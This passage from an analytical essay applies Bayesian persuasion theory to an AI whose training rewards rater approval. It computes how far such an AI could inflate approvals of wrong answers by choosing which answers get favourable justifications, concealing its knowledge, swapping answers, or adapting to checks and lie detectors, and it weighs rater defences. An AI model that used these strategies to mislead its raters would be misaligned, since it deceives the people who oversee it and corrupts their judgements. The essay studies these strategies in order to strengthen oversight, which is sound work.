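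The gatekeeper from the previous section also approved only when certain, but even then was indifferent between approving and rejecting, so the slightest reluctance could end all approvals. A rater with even stakes doesn't have this problem, because they clearly prefer to approve an answer they know is correct.

### Can the rater keep the commitment?

If the AI believes that the standard is 0.75 and meets it, the rater approves willingly and loses nothing by having committed to the standard. The commitment is harder to keep when the AI falls short. Suppose it sends the favourable message with all 300 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, which gives a posterior of 0.6. A rater who keeps the commitment rejects all 500 answers and gains nothing, whereas approving them would gain 300 and lose 200. A rater who cares only about these answers will therefore approve them.

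Raters are tempted to approve an answer at any posterior above 0.5, even if they have announced a stricter threshold. An AI that expects this can ignore the announced threshold and aim just above 0.5, which shrinks the rater's gain almost to nothing. A trained model doesn't have to predict the rater's weakness. If raters approve answers at 0.6 while their instructions say 0.75, training rewards the signal that produced 0.6.

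Training can make the commitment easier to keep, because the rater usually isn't the person who will use the answer. A rater who rejects an answer that is 60% likely to be correct loses only what the developer would have paid for approving it, so the developer can choose the rater's stakes. A bonus for every correct judgement gives the rater a threshold of 0.5, even if the instructions set a different one. If the developer pays 1 for each right approval and deducts 3 for each wrong one, the threshold becomes 0.75. By the earlier argument, the rater earns nothing on average from these payments, so the developer would also need to pay a fixed wage. The developer, whose own stakes are even, gains 200 per 1,000 answers before wages. This scheme works only if the developer can later find out which answers were correct, at least for a random sample.

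A rater might also be able to send an answer back for more evidence. Henry and Ottaviani analyse a regulator who can't commit to a standard but can refuse an application and wait while the company continues its research. This regulator demands stronger evidence than the basic threshold requires, because approval at that threshold is worth nothing on average, so the regulator loses nothing by waiting and further evidence might help. When research is free and neither side minds delay, the regulator ends up with full information even without commitment. More rounds of argument can't raise the AI's ceiling, but here they help the rater because the company has to keep producing evidence to get approval. The evidence in this model comes from trials whose results the company can't choose, so a rater gains nothing by waiting if the AI only rewords its argument.

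### When the AI is unsure

So far the AI has known which of its answers are correct. Suppose instead that a quarter of its answers are 90% likely to be correct, the rest are 10% likely, and the AI knows only which group each answer is in. The base rate is still 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow's results still apply if we treat the AI's evidence about the answer as the "state", but no message can move the rater's posterior above 0.9 or below 0.1.

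At t = 0.5, the AI's best signal sends the favourable message with all 250 strong answers and 250 of the 750 weak ones. Of these 500 answers, 225 + 25 = 250 are correct, so the posterior is exactly 0.5. The same calculation for other standards, with even stakes for the rater, gives:

| Standard | Approved, out of 1,000 | Correct approved | Wrong approved | Rater's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
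| 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 308 | 231 | 77 | 154 |
| 0.9 | 250 | 225 | 25 | 200 |
| Above 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For approval thresholds t between 0.3 and 0.9, the maximum approval rate is 0.2/(t − 0.1). This again follows from Markov's inequality, now applied to the posterior minus its new minimum of 0.1.

When the AI is not fully informed, a stricter threshold can make the rater reject correct answers. At a threshold of 0.9, the rater misses 75 of the 300 correct answers, all of them among those the AI rates as weak, but still gets the full value of the AI's information, which is 200. At 0.91, the rater gets no value, because the AI can't support any answer that strongly. Rejecting every uncertain answer worked perfectly against a fully informed AI, but here it is as bad for the rater as having no AI.

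In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer a question only if their chance of being right was above a target stated in the prompt. They started from the same penalty of t/(1−t) for mistakes and rescaled the rewards to keep training stable. For a model with 4 billion parameters, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it declined from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%. That is still below 0.9, so a rater who required 0.9 and knew only that the model had chosen to answer would have rejected all of those answers.

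These averages combine very different results across subjects. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model was right 92% of the time when it had to answer every question, and its accuracy never fell below the target. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, it was right about 5% of the time when it had to answer, and its accuracy fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average. A single strict standard could therefore let through nearly all the answers in one subject and almost none in another. This is a small model, and a better-informed one could meet higher standards. It was also trained using the correct answers rather than a rater's approval, so the experiment measures how well the model can identify its own errors and does not test persuasion.

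### If the rater doesn't know what the AI knows

The best standard in the example is exactly 0.9, but the rater can only choose it if they know how well informed the AI is. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2023) studies this problem for a receiver who commits to a decision rule before the sender chooses a signal. The rule can depend on both the signal and the message. If the receiver knows which signals are available, a rule called "shoot-the-agent" works perfectly. Under this rule, the receiver responds normally if the sender uses the most useful available signal, and otherwise takes the action the sender likes least. But if the receiver expects a signal that the sender doesn't have, every choice the sender can make triggers the punishment.

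Bergemann and colleagues' alternative is a quota, where the receiver fixes in advance how often to take each action and uses the evidence only to decide which cases get which action. They prove that the best quota minimises the receiver's worst-case regret, which is how far the receiver falls short of what it could have achieved if it had known the sender's preferences and available signals.

In the rating task, the rater might approve exactly 25% of answers. With even stakes and an AI that shares all it knows, the rater's calculated gain per 1,000 answers is 200 with the unsure AI and 250 with a fully informed one. If the AI knows nothing about which answers are correct, the rater approves 250 at random, 175 of them wrong, and loses 100, which a strict standard would have prevented.

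A quota also removes the AI's reason to mislead, since it gets the same number of approvals whatever it says. But an AI that cares only about approval would then have no reason to inform the rater either. The proof assumes that the sender shares the receiver's goal and also prefers certain actions, however strongly. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that this could describe a generative AI whose training rewards depend on the style of its output.

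An AI may also have reason to hide how much it knows. Suppose a less informed AI has a 55% chance of being right on half its answers and a 5% chance on the other half. If it reveals the chance for each answer, a rater with a threshold of 0.5 approves 50% of its answers. A fully informed AI that reveals everything gets only the 30% that are right approved, so it would get more approved by pretending to be the less informed AI.

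Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, analyse a principal who can verify any option an agent discloses but can't see what the agent conceals. They assume that more capable agents have every option that less capable ones have, and more. To stop agents concealing their abilities, the principal must promise more capable agents at least as much as less capable ones. The best rule divides agents into ranges of ability. Within each range, the principal either treats every agent as if their abilities were known or gives them all the same payoff. Because the better AI in our example can't be promised less than the cruder one, the rater can't reduce it to 30% approval while still approving half of the cruder one's answers.

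### The trade-off in drug regulation

Drug regulators do commit to standards in advance. Henry and Ottaviani interpret the powers that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, as the ability to set an approval standard before research begins. In their model, if research were free, the best standard would be certainty, with no wrong approvals or wrong rejections. Real trials are expensive, and a company facing a stricter standard gives up sooner after bad results, so the regulator misses more good drugs.

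This changes how the regulator should use commitment. A regulator that can't commit keeps asking for more evidence, which discourages research. When some research is worthwhile, the regulator does best to commit to a standard below the one it would otherwise demand but still above the threshold implied by its stakes. This commitment is also hard to keep, because the best standard rises with the regulator's belief, so after good results the regulator would like to demand more than it promised. A rater facing a fully informed AI is instead tempted to accept less.

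Henry and Ottaviani also find that when research is costly enough, society does better if the company can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request than if the regulator commits to a standard, counting both the company's profits and the regulator's payoff. There is little reason to count an AI's reward this way, and if only the evaluator's payoff matters, being able to commit to a standard never hurts.

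*Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) shows that the best rule lowers the approval standard over the course of the research. Henry and Ottaviani, drawing on an earlier version of the paper, explain that the regulator keeps the original standard until the company is about to quit, then lowers it just enough to keep the research going, though never below the regulator's own threshold. For the unsure AI, this suggests starting with a high standard and lowering it if nothing qualifies. However, an AI that loses nothing by withholding evidence could wait for the standard to fall.

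Strict standards can also discourage bad applications. In an example from *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), a trial costs $10 million and approval brings $1 billion in profit. If an ineffective drug has only a 0.5% chance of passing, a company that knows its drug doesn't work would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't apply. The company would apply if the chance were above 1%, because it would then make money on average.

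Once a standard is strict enough to keep out all the ineffective drugs, making it stricter only keeps out effective ones. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, calculate this critical cutoff for a regulator who approves drugs when the p-value is below it, so a lower cutoff is stricter. They assume companies know how effective their drugs are and choose the size of their trials. Using public data on costs and revenues, they find that the common cutoff of 0.05 is about right for drugs with roughly the median revenue in each category they studied. For a cancer drug with about $5 billion in revenue, the critical cutoff is between 0.1 and 0.2. In their model, a cutoff of 0.05 keeps some effective drugs of this kind off the market without preventing any more false approvals.

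An application fee wouldn't discourage a persuasive AI the way it discourages drug companies. Suppose the fee for each answer is a tenth of the reward for an approval. In the standard example, a fully informed AI would withhold the 400 answers the rater would reject and submit the other 600. The rater would approve all 600, including 300 wrong ones. The fee works on drug companies because an ineffective drug usually fails its trial, whereas the AI chooses which wrong answers get the favourable message and can predict that the rater will approve them.

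## What does a more suspicious rater change?

A rater may distrust an AI because they think most of its answers are wrong, or because they doubt that its messages follow a fixed rule. A low opinion of the AI's accuracy reduces the number of wrong answers it can get approved, and no correct answers lose approval if the AI knows which ones are correct. Doubt about the rule has no effect until it passes a threshold, beyond which the rater rejects every answer.

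### A rater who is wrong about the base rate

Let q now stand for the rater's belief, before reading a justification, that an answer is correct. The true share of correct answers is still p. The rater knows the signal, in which the favourable message accompanies a share a of correct answers and a share b of wrong ones. They approve when

qa/(qa + (1−q)b) ≥ t, which is the same as b ≤ a × q(1−t)/((1−q)t).

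The AI can make b largest by attaching the message to every correct answer, so that a = 1. The highest false-approval rate is therefore

min(1, q(1−t)/((1−q)t)).

This is the earlier formula with q in place of p, and it does not depend on the true base rate. The rater's own belief determines how much more likely a message must be with a correct answer than with a wrong one before they will approve. The base rate affects only how many answers are correct.

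The formula gives these results for 1,000 answers, 300 of them correct:

| Rater | Belief q | Threshold t | Highest false-approval rate | Wrong approved | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtrusting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 44% | 311 | 51% |
| Accurate | 0.3 | 0.9 | 4.8% | 33 | 10% |
| Accurate | 0.3 | 0.5 | 43% | 300 | 50% |
| Suspicious | 0.15 | 0.5 | 18% | 124 | 29% |

All four raters approve the 300 correct answers. The overtrusting rater wants at most 10% of the answers they approve to be wrong, but 51% are. Despite their strict threshold, they are no better protected than a rater who knows the base rate and uses a threshold of 0.5. A rater could come to overtrust the AI by learning on easy questions that it is right 80% of the time and then moving to hard ones.

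### A mistaken belief works like a different threshold

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, study a sender and a receiver who start with different beliefs and know that they disagree. Both understand the experiment, so they agree on how likely each result is in each state. Alonso and Câmara prove that one player's posterior can then be calculated from the other's without knowing which experiment the sender ran. With two states, the conversion multiplies the odds by a constant. If we take the true base rate as one of the two starting beliefs, it becomes

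rater's posterior odds = true posterior odds × [q/(1−q)] / [p/(1−p)].

For the overtrusting rater, the constant is about 9.3. When a favourable answer has a 49% chance of being correct, this rater puts the chance at 90%, so their threshold of 0.9 works like one of 0.49. For the suspicious rater, the constant is about 0.41, and their threshold of 0.5 works like one of 0.71.

Alonso and Câmara conclude that disagreement does not give the sender "more ways" to persuade. In the rating task, the AI faces the same problem as before with a different threshold, and two messages are still enough. But disagreement changes how well the averaging rule protects the rater. The rater expects their posteriors to average to q, but how often each posterior actually occurs depends on p. The overtrusting rater expects an average of 0.8, while the actual average is 0.55.

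Suspicion can also have the same effect as committing to a standard. A suspicious rater isn't tempted to relax the standard, because they believe the favourable answers are only 50% likely to be correct. With even stakes, they gain about 176 per 1,000 answers, while a rater who knows the true base rate gains nothing.

A more suspicious rater can do worse if the AI is unsure of its answers. In the earlier example, 250 of 1,000 answers are 90% likely to be correct and the rest are 10% likely. A rater who believes that 5% of the AI's answers are correct gives the 250 stronger answers a 53% chance of being correct and, at a threshold of 0.5, approves them. If the rater believes that only 4% are correct, that chance falls to 47%, so the rater rejects everything and misses a gain of nearly 200.

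If a rater's belief that an answer is correct is exactly zero, any message that sometimes accompanies wrong answers leaves it at zero. A conclusive proof is an event they thought impossible, so Bayes' rule doesn't define how their belief should change. Galperti (2015) models such receivers in *Hide or Surprise?*. A receiver who meets evidence that their theory cannot explain adopts a new prior and updates that instead. If the evidence is inconclusive, they keep the old theory and interpret the evidence within it. In his example, a judge is sure that the damage in a lawsuit is either $0 or $2, so evidence that could arise from damage of $1 or $2 convinces him that it is $2.

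### Would the rater notice the mistake?

Alonso and Câmara's players see the result of one experiment, so they have little opportunity to find out who was right. A rater sees many answers. The overtrusting rater expects about 889 favourable messages per 1,000 answers and receives 611. If they know that the message accompanies every correct answer and 44.4% of wrong ones, they can solve for the base rate:

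p = (0.611 − 0.444)/(1 − 0.444) = 0.3.

A rater who knows the signal and counts the messages should therefore not overtrust the AI for long. The same calculation would correct the suspicious rater, who expects 300 favourable messages and receives about 424. Once this rater learned the true base rate, the AI could again get 300 wrong answers approved.

With three or more possible states, a sender can also gain from the disagreement itself. Alonso and Câmara describe a politician who wants a bureaucrat to put as much effort as possible into a project, where effort equals the benefit the bureaucrat expects. The benefit may be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and the bureaucrat, who is much more optimistic, gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. Without any experiment, the bureaucrat's effort is 1.7. The politician expects that revealing the true benefit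 would lower average effort to 1.1, but that an experiment showing only whether the benefit is 1.5 would raise it to 1.8. If the benefit is not 1.5, the bureaucrat concludes that it is probably 2, while the politician thinks that it is almost certainly 1.

This experiment gives the good result in both the best and the worst case. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik and colleagues, 2020) shows that the politician would have no such opportunity if better results always had to indicate higher benefits. Under that restriction, the sender does best to reveal nothing when the receiver is already the more optimistic of the two, in a suitably ordered way, and the sender's payoff is concave in the receiver's expectation.

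### Doubting that messages follow the rule

A rater who knows the base rate may still suspect that some messages don't follow the reporting rule the sender announced. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models this with a single number, the sender's credibility, written here as x. With probability x, the message follows the rule. Otherwise, the sender sees the true state and picks any message. The rater knows x but can't tell which process produced the message. When x = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian persuasion, and when x = 0, it is cheap talk.

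Something similar could happen if a developer published figures on how often a model's confident justifications accompany wrong answers, but some of the justifications raters saw came from a later version that training had pushed further towards winning approval.

In Lipnowski and colleagues' main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible and asks the central bank for a report on the economy. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it thinks the chance of a good economy is at least 3/4, nothing if the chance is below 1/4, and 1 in between.

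A fully credible bank's best report leaves the firm with a belief of 3/4 that the economy is good half the time and 1/4 the other half, so the firm invests 1.5 on average. If credibility drops to 2/3 and the bank uses the same report, the leader would send the good message whenever she could interfere, and the firm would no longer believe it enough to invest 2. She does best to commission a report that fully reveals the state of the economy. The firm then receives the good message in every good economy and, because of her interference, in a third of the bad ones. The message therefore raises the firm's belief to exactly 3/4, and average investment is 4/3. When credibility is below 2/3, the leader can't persuade the firm to invest 2 even with a fully revealing report, so the firm invests 1.

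The firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 when the bank is fully credible to 1/3 when the bank's credibility is 2/3. Lipnowski and colleagues call this gain from lower credibility "productive mistrust".

### How much credibility the AI needs

In the rating task, the AI always sends the favourable message when it departs from the rule. A share 1−x of the wrong answers therefore gets the favourable message whatever rule the AI has announced. In the standard example, the rater approves only if at most 300 of the 700 wrong answers carry that message, so the AI needs

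700(1−x) ≤ 300, or x ≥ 4/7.

If the AI is at least this credible, it can still reach the 60% ceiling by announcing a more truthful rule. The following figures come from applying the model to the standard example:

| Credibility x | Wrong answers favoured under the announced rule | Wrong answers favoured in practice | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 43% | 60% |
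| 0.6 | 5% | 43% | 60% |
| 4/7 (0.571) | 0% | 43% | 60% |
| 0.5 | any | at least 50% | 0% |

At x = 0.8, for example, 140 wrong answers get the favourable message because the AI ignores the rule. The rater will tolerate 300, so the AI can also give the message to 160 of the 560 wrong answers for which it follows the rule. As credibility falls, departures from the rule account for more of the 300, so the rule has to give the favourable message to fewer wrong answers. At x = 4/7, the announced rule reveals the truth about every answer. An auditor who examined only answers produced under that rule would find no deception, although half of the answers the rater approves are wrong.

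This extra honesty is not a case of productive mistrust, where the receiver gains from the sender's lower credibility, because the mix of correct and wrong answers behind each message stays the same. In the central-bank example, a fully credible bank's bad message leaves the receiver with a belief of 1/4, so lower credibility can force the bank to reveal more. In the standard example, the rater is already certain that the answer is wrong after an unfavourable message. Lipnowski and colleagues show more generally that the receiver need not gain from lower credibility when the sender's best signal either reveals the state or wins the sender's favourite action.

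The AI also has to adapt to the rater's doubt. Suppose it keeps the rule that is optimal under full credibility and x falls to 0.95. The favourable message now accompanies 320 wrong answers and 300 correct ones. The posterior probability that an answer with this message is correct drops to 0.48, so the rater rejects everything. A small safety margin would prevent this, as it did when the AI didn't know the threshold exactly.

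### Why the collapse takes the correct answers with it

At x = 0.5, 350 wrong answers get the favourable message along with the 300 correct ones, even under a completely truthful rule. The posterior is 0.46. The rater can't tell which messages followed the rule, so they reject all 650 answers, including every correct one.

The AI can't avoid this by using more complicated signals. When it departs from the rule, it uses only messages with the highest chance of approval. Those messages together cover at least 350 wrong answers and at most 300 correct ones, so at least one of them has a posterior below 0.5. The rater rejects that message, so the highest chance of approval is zero.

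A rater with even stakes loses nothing from the collapse, because the AI's best signal was worth nothing to them. But a rater loses a lot if the AI would otherwise have been mostly truthful, or if they have committed to a high standard that forced it to be.

For any base rate below the threshold, the minimum credibility is 1 minus the highest false-approval rate:

x = (t − p)/(t(1 − p)).

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, derive the same minimum for a model with two states and two actions, which they also tested in the laboratory. With p = 0.3, it rises quickly with the approval threshold:

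| Threshold t | Minimum credibility |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% |
| 0.75 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 95% |
| 0.99 | 99.6% |

A rater with a threshold of 0.9 therefore rejects everything if the AI ignores the rule in slightly more than 5% of its messages. A more accurate AI, with 80% of its answers correct, needs a credibility of only 56% at the same threshold. If the rater also misjudges the AI's accuracy, their belief q replaces p in the formula, so the two kinds of suspicion reinforce each other. With q = 0.15 and t = 0.5, the suspicious rater requires a credibility of 82%, while a rater who knows the AI's accuracy requires 57%.

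This limits how much a rater can gain from committing to a strict standard. Suppose the stakes are even and credibility is 0.9. At least 70 wrong answers carry the favourable message, so the rater's posterior after seeing it can't exceed 300/370, or about 0.81. With a standard of 0.81, the rater approves 300 correct answers and 70 wrong ones, for a net gain of 230. With a standard of 0.82, the rater approves nothing. If the AI were fully credible, the gain would keep rising towards 300 as the standard became stricter.

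Lipnowski and colleagues prove that sudden drops like these are common. In their model, if a fully informed receiver would not choose the sender's favourite action in some state, a drop occurs at some combination of prior belief and credibility. The first small loss of credibility rarely causes the drop, and does so only if the receiver must rule out some state completely before taking the sender's favourite action. The gatekeeper who approves only when certain (t = 1) is such a case, because the minimum credibility is 100% and any loss of credibility ends all approvals.

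### No credibility at all

When x = 0, the AI chooses every message after seeing the answer. It would never send a message that won approval less often than another it could send, so all the messages it uses must earn it the same payoff. On the graph of the AI's payoff, this means it can join only points at the same height, whereas full commitment also let it join points at different heights. Lipnowski and colleagues call the resulting curve the quasiconcave envelope, which is the lowest curve on or above the payoff that never dips and rises again.

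The step function in the rating task never decreases, so it equals its own envelope. The approval rate is zero for any base rate below the threshold and 100% at or above it. In the central-bank example, the payoff is a staircase, and the leader gets an investment of 1, the same as if she said nothing.

For credibility between 0 and 1, Lipnowski and colleagues' main theorem combines the two curves. The sender's most persuasive messages must contain at least a share 1−x of the cases from every state, the condition that produced the 4/7 above. The other messages come only from the announced rule and can't be worth more to the sender than the messages it sends when it interferes.

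### If the AI can hide proof but not fake it

So far, the AI could attach any message to any answer. Fréchette and colleagues also analyse verifiable messages. In the rating task, the AI can then prove that a correct answer is correct, admit that a wrong one is wrong, or stay silent. Under full commitment, the approval ceiling stays the same. The AI announces that it will stay silent on the correct answers and 3/7 of the wrong ones, and the rater approves when it is silent.

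Doubt now helps the rater, because an AI that ignores its rule shows the proof when the answer is correct and stays silent when the answer is wrong. Silence therefore becomes stronger evidence of a wrong answer as credibility falls. By Fréchette and colleagues' formula, the rater in the standard example stops approving answers without proof when credibility, x, is below 0.7. The AI then has to prove every correct answer, and the rater approves all 300 of them and no wrong ones. At x = 0.8, the AI can still get 240 wrong answers approved, compared with 300 at full credibility. These results assume that the AI shows its proof when either proof or silence would win approval.

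This differs from suspecting that the AI has hidden some of its failed attempts. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) shows that a sender who secretly runs several experiments and reports only the most favourable result can do as well as under full commitment, even when the receiver expects this selective reporting.

### When the rater sees only how often each message is used

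Raters usually can't observe the rule behind the messages, but they can count how often each message appears. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies a sender who can secretly switch to any rule that uses each message as often as the announced one. Lin and Liu call a rule credible if no such switch would benefit the sender, given how the receiver responds to each message. Credibility here is a condition on the sender's incentives, whereas Lipnowski and colleagues use the word for a probability.

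Two of Lin and Liu's examples use the same numbers as the standard example. In one, a dealer rates used cars for a buyer. With full commitment, she would use the same optimal signal as before and pass 60% of the cars. But an unsold good car is worth more to her than an unsold bad one, so she would secretly fail all the good cars and pass an equal number of additional bad ones instead. The buyer would still see 60% of cars pass, but all of them would be bad. A buyer who understands this won't trust the ratings, so no cars sell.

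In the other example, a school grades students for an employer. The school wants every student to find a job, but values a job for a strong student more than one for a weak student. Swapping strong students for weak ones would leave the school worse off, so the optimal grading rule still holds.

With two states and two actions, the result depends on whether approval is worth more to the sender when the answer is correct or when it is wrong. The sender can still use the optimal signal if approval is worth more for correct answers, as in the school. If it is worth more for wrong answers, the rater can learn nothing useful, as with the used cars. An AI rewarded equally for every approval falls exactly between these cases. It gains nothing by swapping correct answers for wrong ones, because the number of approvals stays the same. Lin and Liu show that every rule is credible when the sender's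 payoff doesn't depend on the state, so the AI can sustain the 60% ceiling if the rater sees only the frequencies.

This is weak protection for the rater, because the AI also loses nothing by swapping. If it attached the favourable message to 600 wrong answers and no correct ones, its reward and the message counts would stay the same as long as the rater kept approving. A small secondary incentive could therefore determine whether it swaps. For example, if training also penalises long justifications, and correct answers take longer to justify than wrong ones, the AI has a reason to swap, and a rater who knows this should reject everything. The developer could give the AI a reason not to swap by checking a random sample of approved answers and adding a small reward for the correct ones.

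An AI that maximizes all approvals and a malicious AI that maximizes only approvals of wrong answers earlier had the same best signal, but their best signals also differ when the rater sees only how often each message is sent. The malicious AI would then replace every correct answer that gets the favourable message with a wrong one. This leaves the message counts unchanged, so a rater who knows the AI's aim approves nothing.

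Counting favourable messages works better against an AI that sends too many of them. If the AI announces the optimal rule but ignores it for 20% of answers and always sends a favourable message for those, the favourable share rises from 60% to 68%. Over 1,000 answers, random variation in that share is typically about 1.5 percentage points, so the 8-point rise would be obvious. Over 100 answers, the variation is about 5 points, and the rater could easily miss the rise.

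### Enforcing the frequencies over time

Lin and Liu assume that the sender must keep the frequencies fixed. Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback*, shows how a receiver could enforce this in a long relationship where the sender never learns what the receiver did. The receiver gives each message a quota within a block of decisions. Once a message reaches its quota, the receiver treats any further uses of it as a different message whose quota is not yet full. In the standard example, a rater working through 1,000 answers would respond to 600 as favourable and 400 as unfavourable, whatever labels the AI attached near the end. If blocks are long enough, the quotas affect only a small fraction of decisions, and a sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the state does as well as it would under full commitment.

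Jain contrasts this with earlier work by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos, who found that repetition does not help such a sender. They required the receiver to respond optimally after every history. Jain allows small departures from the optimum, and the quotas depend on them, because near the end of a block the rater may have to approve an answer that the AI has labelled unfavourable. Jain's sender also gets no feedback, which fits a frozen model better than one still being trained on the rater's decisions.

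If the truth eventually comes out, the rater can use a record of accuracy instead. In Best and Quigley's *Persuasion for the long run*, a sender that can't commit faces a series of short-lived receivers and cares about its public record. Even when receivers can monitor accuracy perfectly, publishing every piece of feedback often reduces what the sender gains from persuasion, because keeping the sender honest requires punishments that actually occur. Publishing only coarse summary statistics can support the full Bayesian persuasion outcome without this loss.

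## What happens when the rater can check the answer independently?

In the standard example, a check that catches half of the wrong answers and never flags a correct one leaves the ceiling unchanged, because the AI responds by attaching the favourable message to twice as many wrong answers. A check that is right 80% of the time on both correct and wrong answers does lower the ceiling, even though it sometimes flags correct answers.

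### Averaging over what the rater might find

Kamenica and Gentzkow extend their model to a receiver with private information. Here, the receiver is the rater, and the private information is the result of the check. The AI, as sender, knows how reliable the check is but not its result. Let μ be the belief that a message would produce on its own. For each μ, we work out what the rater would do after each possible result, then average the AI's payoff over those results. This average replaces the step on the earlier graph, and the AI's best payoff is again the height of the concave envelope at the base rate. The method is the same if the rater runs the check after reading the message.

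A check can't raise the approval ceiling above p/t. The rater's posteriors after the check still average to p, so the Markov proof still applies.

### A check that never flags a correct answer

The raters in Wen and colleagues' programming task could write their own tests. A sound test never fails a correct program, but a wrong program may pass it. Suppose such a check catches a share d of wrong answers. The posterior for an answer that passes is

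μ/(μ + (1−μ)(1−d)).

With d = 0.5, this reaches the threshold of 0.5 when μ is 1/3. At that belief the rater approves all the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so the AI's payoff is 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 2/3. The envelope is a straight line from the origin to this point. At μ = 0.3 its height is 0.6, the same as without the check.

The following figures, calculated from the model, show how the AI adapts. In each row, the AI also attaches the favourable message to all 300 correct answers.

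| Share caught, d | Wrong answers given the favourable message | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 429 | 129 | 300 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 600 | 300 | 300 | 60% |
| 4/7 (0.571) | 700 | 400 | 300 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 700 | 560 | 140 | 44% |

Above d = 4/7, the AI is already recommending every wrong answer. It then does best to send the same message with every answer, so the rater's decision depends only on the check. The highest false-approval rate is therefore the smaller of 1−d and the maximum rate without a check.

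The stricter the rater, the more wrong answers a check must catch before it lowers the maximum share of wrong approvals any further. If 30% of answers are correct and the rater's approval threshold is 0.9, the check must catch more than 95% of wrong answers. But if the rater would approve every answer unread, any check that catches wrong answers lowers the maximum. For example, when 95% of answers are correct and the threshold is 0.9, catching half of the wrong ones cuts the maximum from 5% of all answers to 2.5%.

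A new check may look more useful than it is. Against the AI's old signal, a check with d = 0.5 would catch 150 of the 300 wrong answers that the rater used to approve. Further training on approval could then raise the number of approved wrong answers back to 300. Training could also lower d by shifting the answers themselves towards mistakes that the check misses.

The AI can compensate like this only if it is adapted to the right value of d. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) includes a sender who considers a range of probabilities that fact-checking will correct a false report. In the standard example, suppose the AI expects d = 0.5 and favours 600 wrong answers, but the check catches only 40% of them. Then 360 wrong answers pass along with the 300 correct ones, and the rater rejects them all. To be safe against every check, the AI would have to favour only 300 wrong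 answers, and a check with d = 0.5 would then permanently halve wrong approvals.

### Checking the claim instead of the answer

Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, study a receiver whose detector flags false messages with some probability. They prove that weak detection changes neither side's payoff, because the sender lies more to make up for it. By their formula, detection starts to matter in the standard example when that probability reaches 4/7.

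Beyond that point, a lie detector is less useful than a check on the answer, because the AI can exploit it by calling correct answers wrong. When the detector exposes such a lie, the rater learns that the answer is correct. By Min and Ederer's formulas, an AI facing an 80% detector would call 56% of the correct answers wrong, and the rater would approve 167 wrong answers per 1,000. A check that catches 80% of wrong answers would let through only 140.

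The AI can also avoid the detector by being vague. Min and Ederer show that if the sender can say "the state is either zero or one", which is never false, detection has no effect however reliable it is. Vagueness doesn't help the AI if the rater tests the answer itself.

A weak check can help an AI that the rater would otherwise ignore. When the AI's credibility is 0.5, at least 350 wrong answers carry the favourable message, and the rater rejects everything. If a check catches 15% of wrong answers, fewer than 300 of those 350 pass, so the rater starts approving again. The AI returns to the 60% ceiling, with 300 wrong approvals instead of none. A rater with even stakes gains nothing from this. Min and Ederer find that when the sender has little commitment power, better detection can leave the receiver strictly worse off.

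### A check that can be wrong in both directions

Suppose the check passes 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If an answer passes, the rater approves it when μ is at least 0.2. If it fails, the rater approves it only when μ is at least 0.8. The AI's average payoff is 0 when μ is below 0.2, 0.2 + 0.6μ when μ is at least 0.2 but below 0.8, and 1 when μ is 0.8 or higher. The envelope joins the points (0, 0), (0.2, 0.32) and (0.8, 1), and its height at μ = 0.3 is 0.433.

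The AI reaches this ceiling with a strong message and a weak one. For 900 answers, a number that avoids fractions, the best signal is:

| Message | Correct | Wrong | Belief before the check | Correct approved | Wrong approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 120 | 30 | 0.8 | 120 | 30 |
| Weak | 150 | 600 | 0.2 | 120 | 120 |
| All answers | 270 | 630 | 0.3 | 240 | 150 |

The rater approves after the strong message even if the check fails, but approves after the weak message only if the check passes. The approval rate falls from 60% to 43.3%, and wrong approvals fall from 30% to 16.7% of all answers. The rater also rejects 30 of the 270 correct answers, or one in nine.

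A rater who used the check and ignored the AI's messages would correctly approve 24% of answers and wrongly approve 14%. The messages add 2.7 percentage points to each figure, so a rater for whom wrong approvals and wrong rejections are equally bad does exactly as well with the messages as without them.

This check lowers the ceiling because each correct answer now yields fewer approvals. Without a check, each correct answer lets the AI get one wrong answer approved, for a total of two approvals. With the weak message, only 80% of correct answers pass the check, and each of those is matched by one approved wrong answer, so the AI gets 1.6 approvals per correct answer. With the strong message, the rater approves correct answers even if they fail the check, but the AI needs four correct answers for each wrong one, so it gets only 1.25 approvals per correct answer. The AI would therefore prefer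 to use the weak message throughout, but that would take 1,080 wrong answers and it has only 630.

When a check never flags correct answers, all of them pass, and the AI can still get one wrong answer approved alongside each correct one, as long as it has enough wrong answers to add. Min and Ederer likewise find that false alarms are what hurt the sender when detection is weak. If a check catches half of the wrong answers but also flags 10% of the correct ones, the ceiling on the approval rate drops from 60% to 54%. The rater is no better off, because they approve 270 correct answers and 270 wrong ones per 1,000.

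### A more accurate check can make the rater worse off

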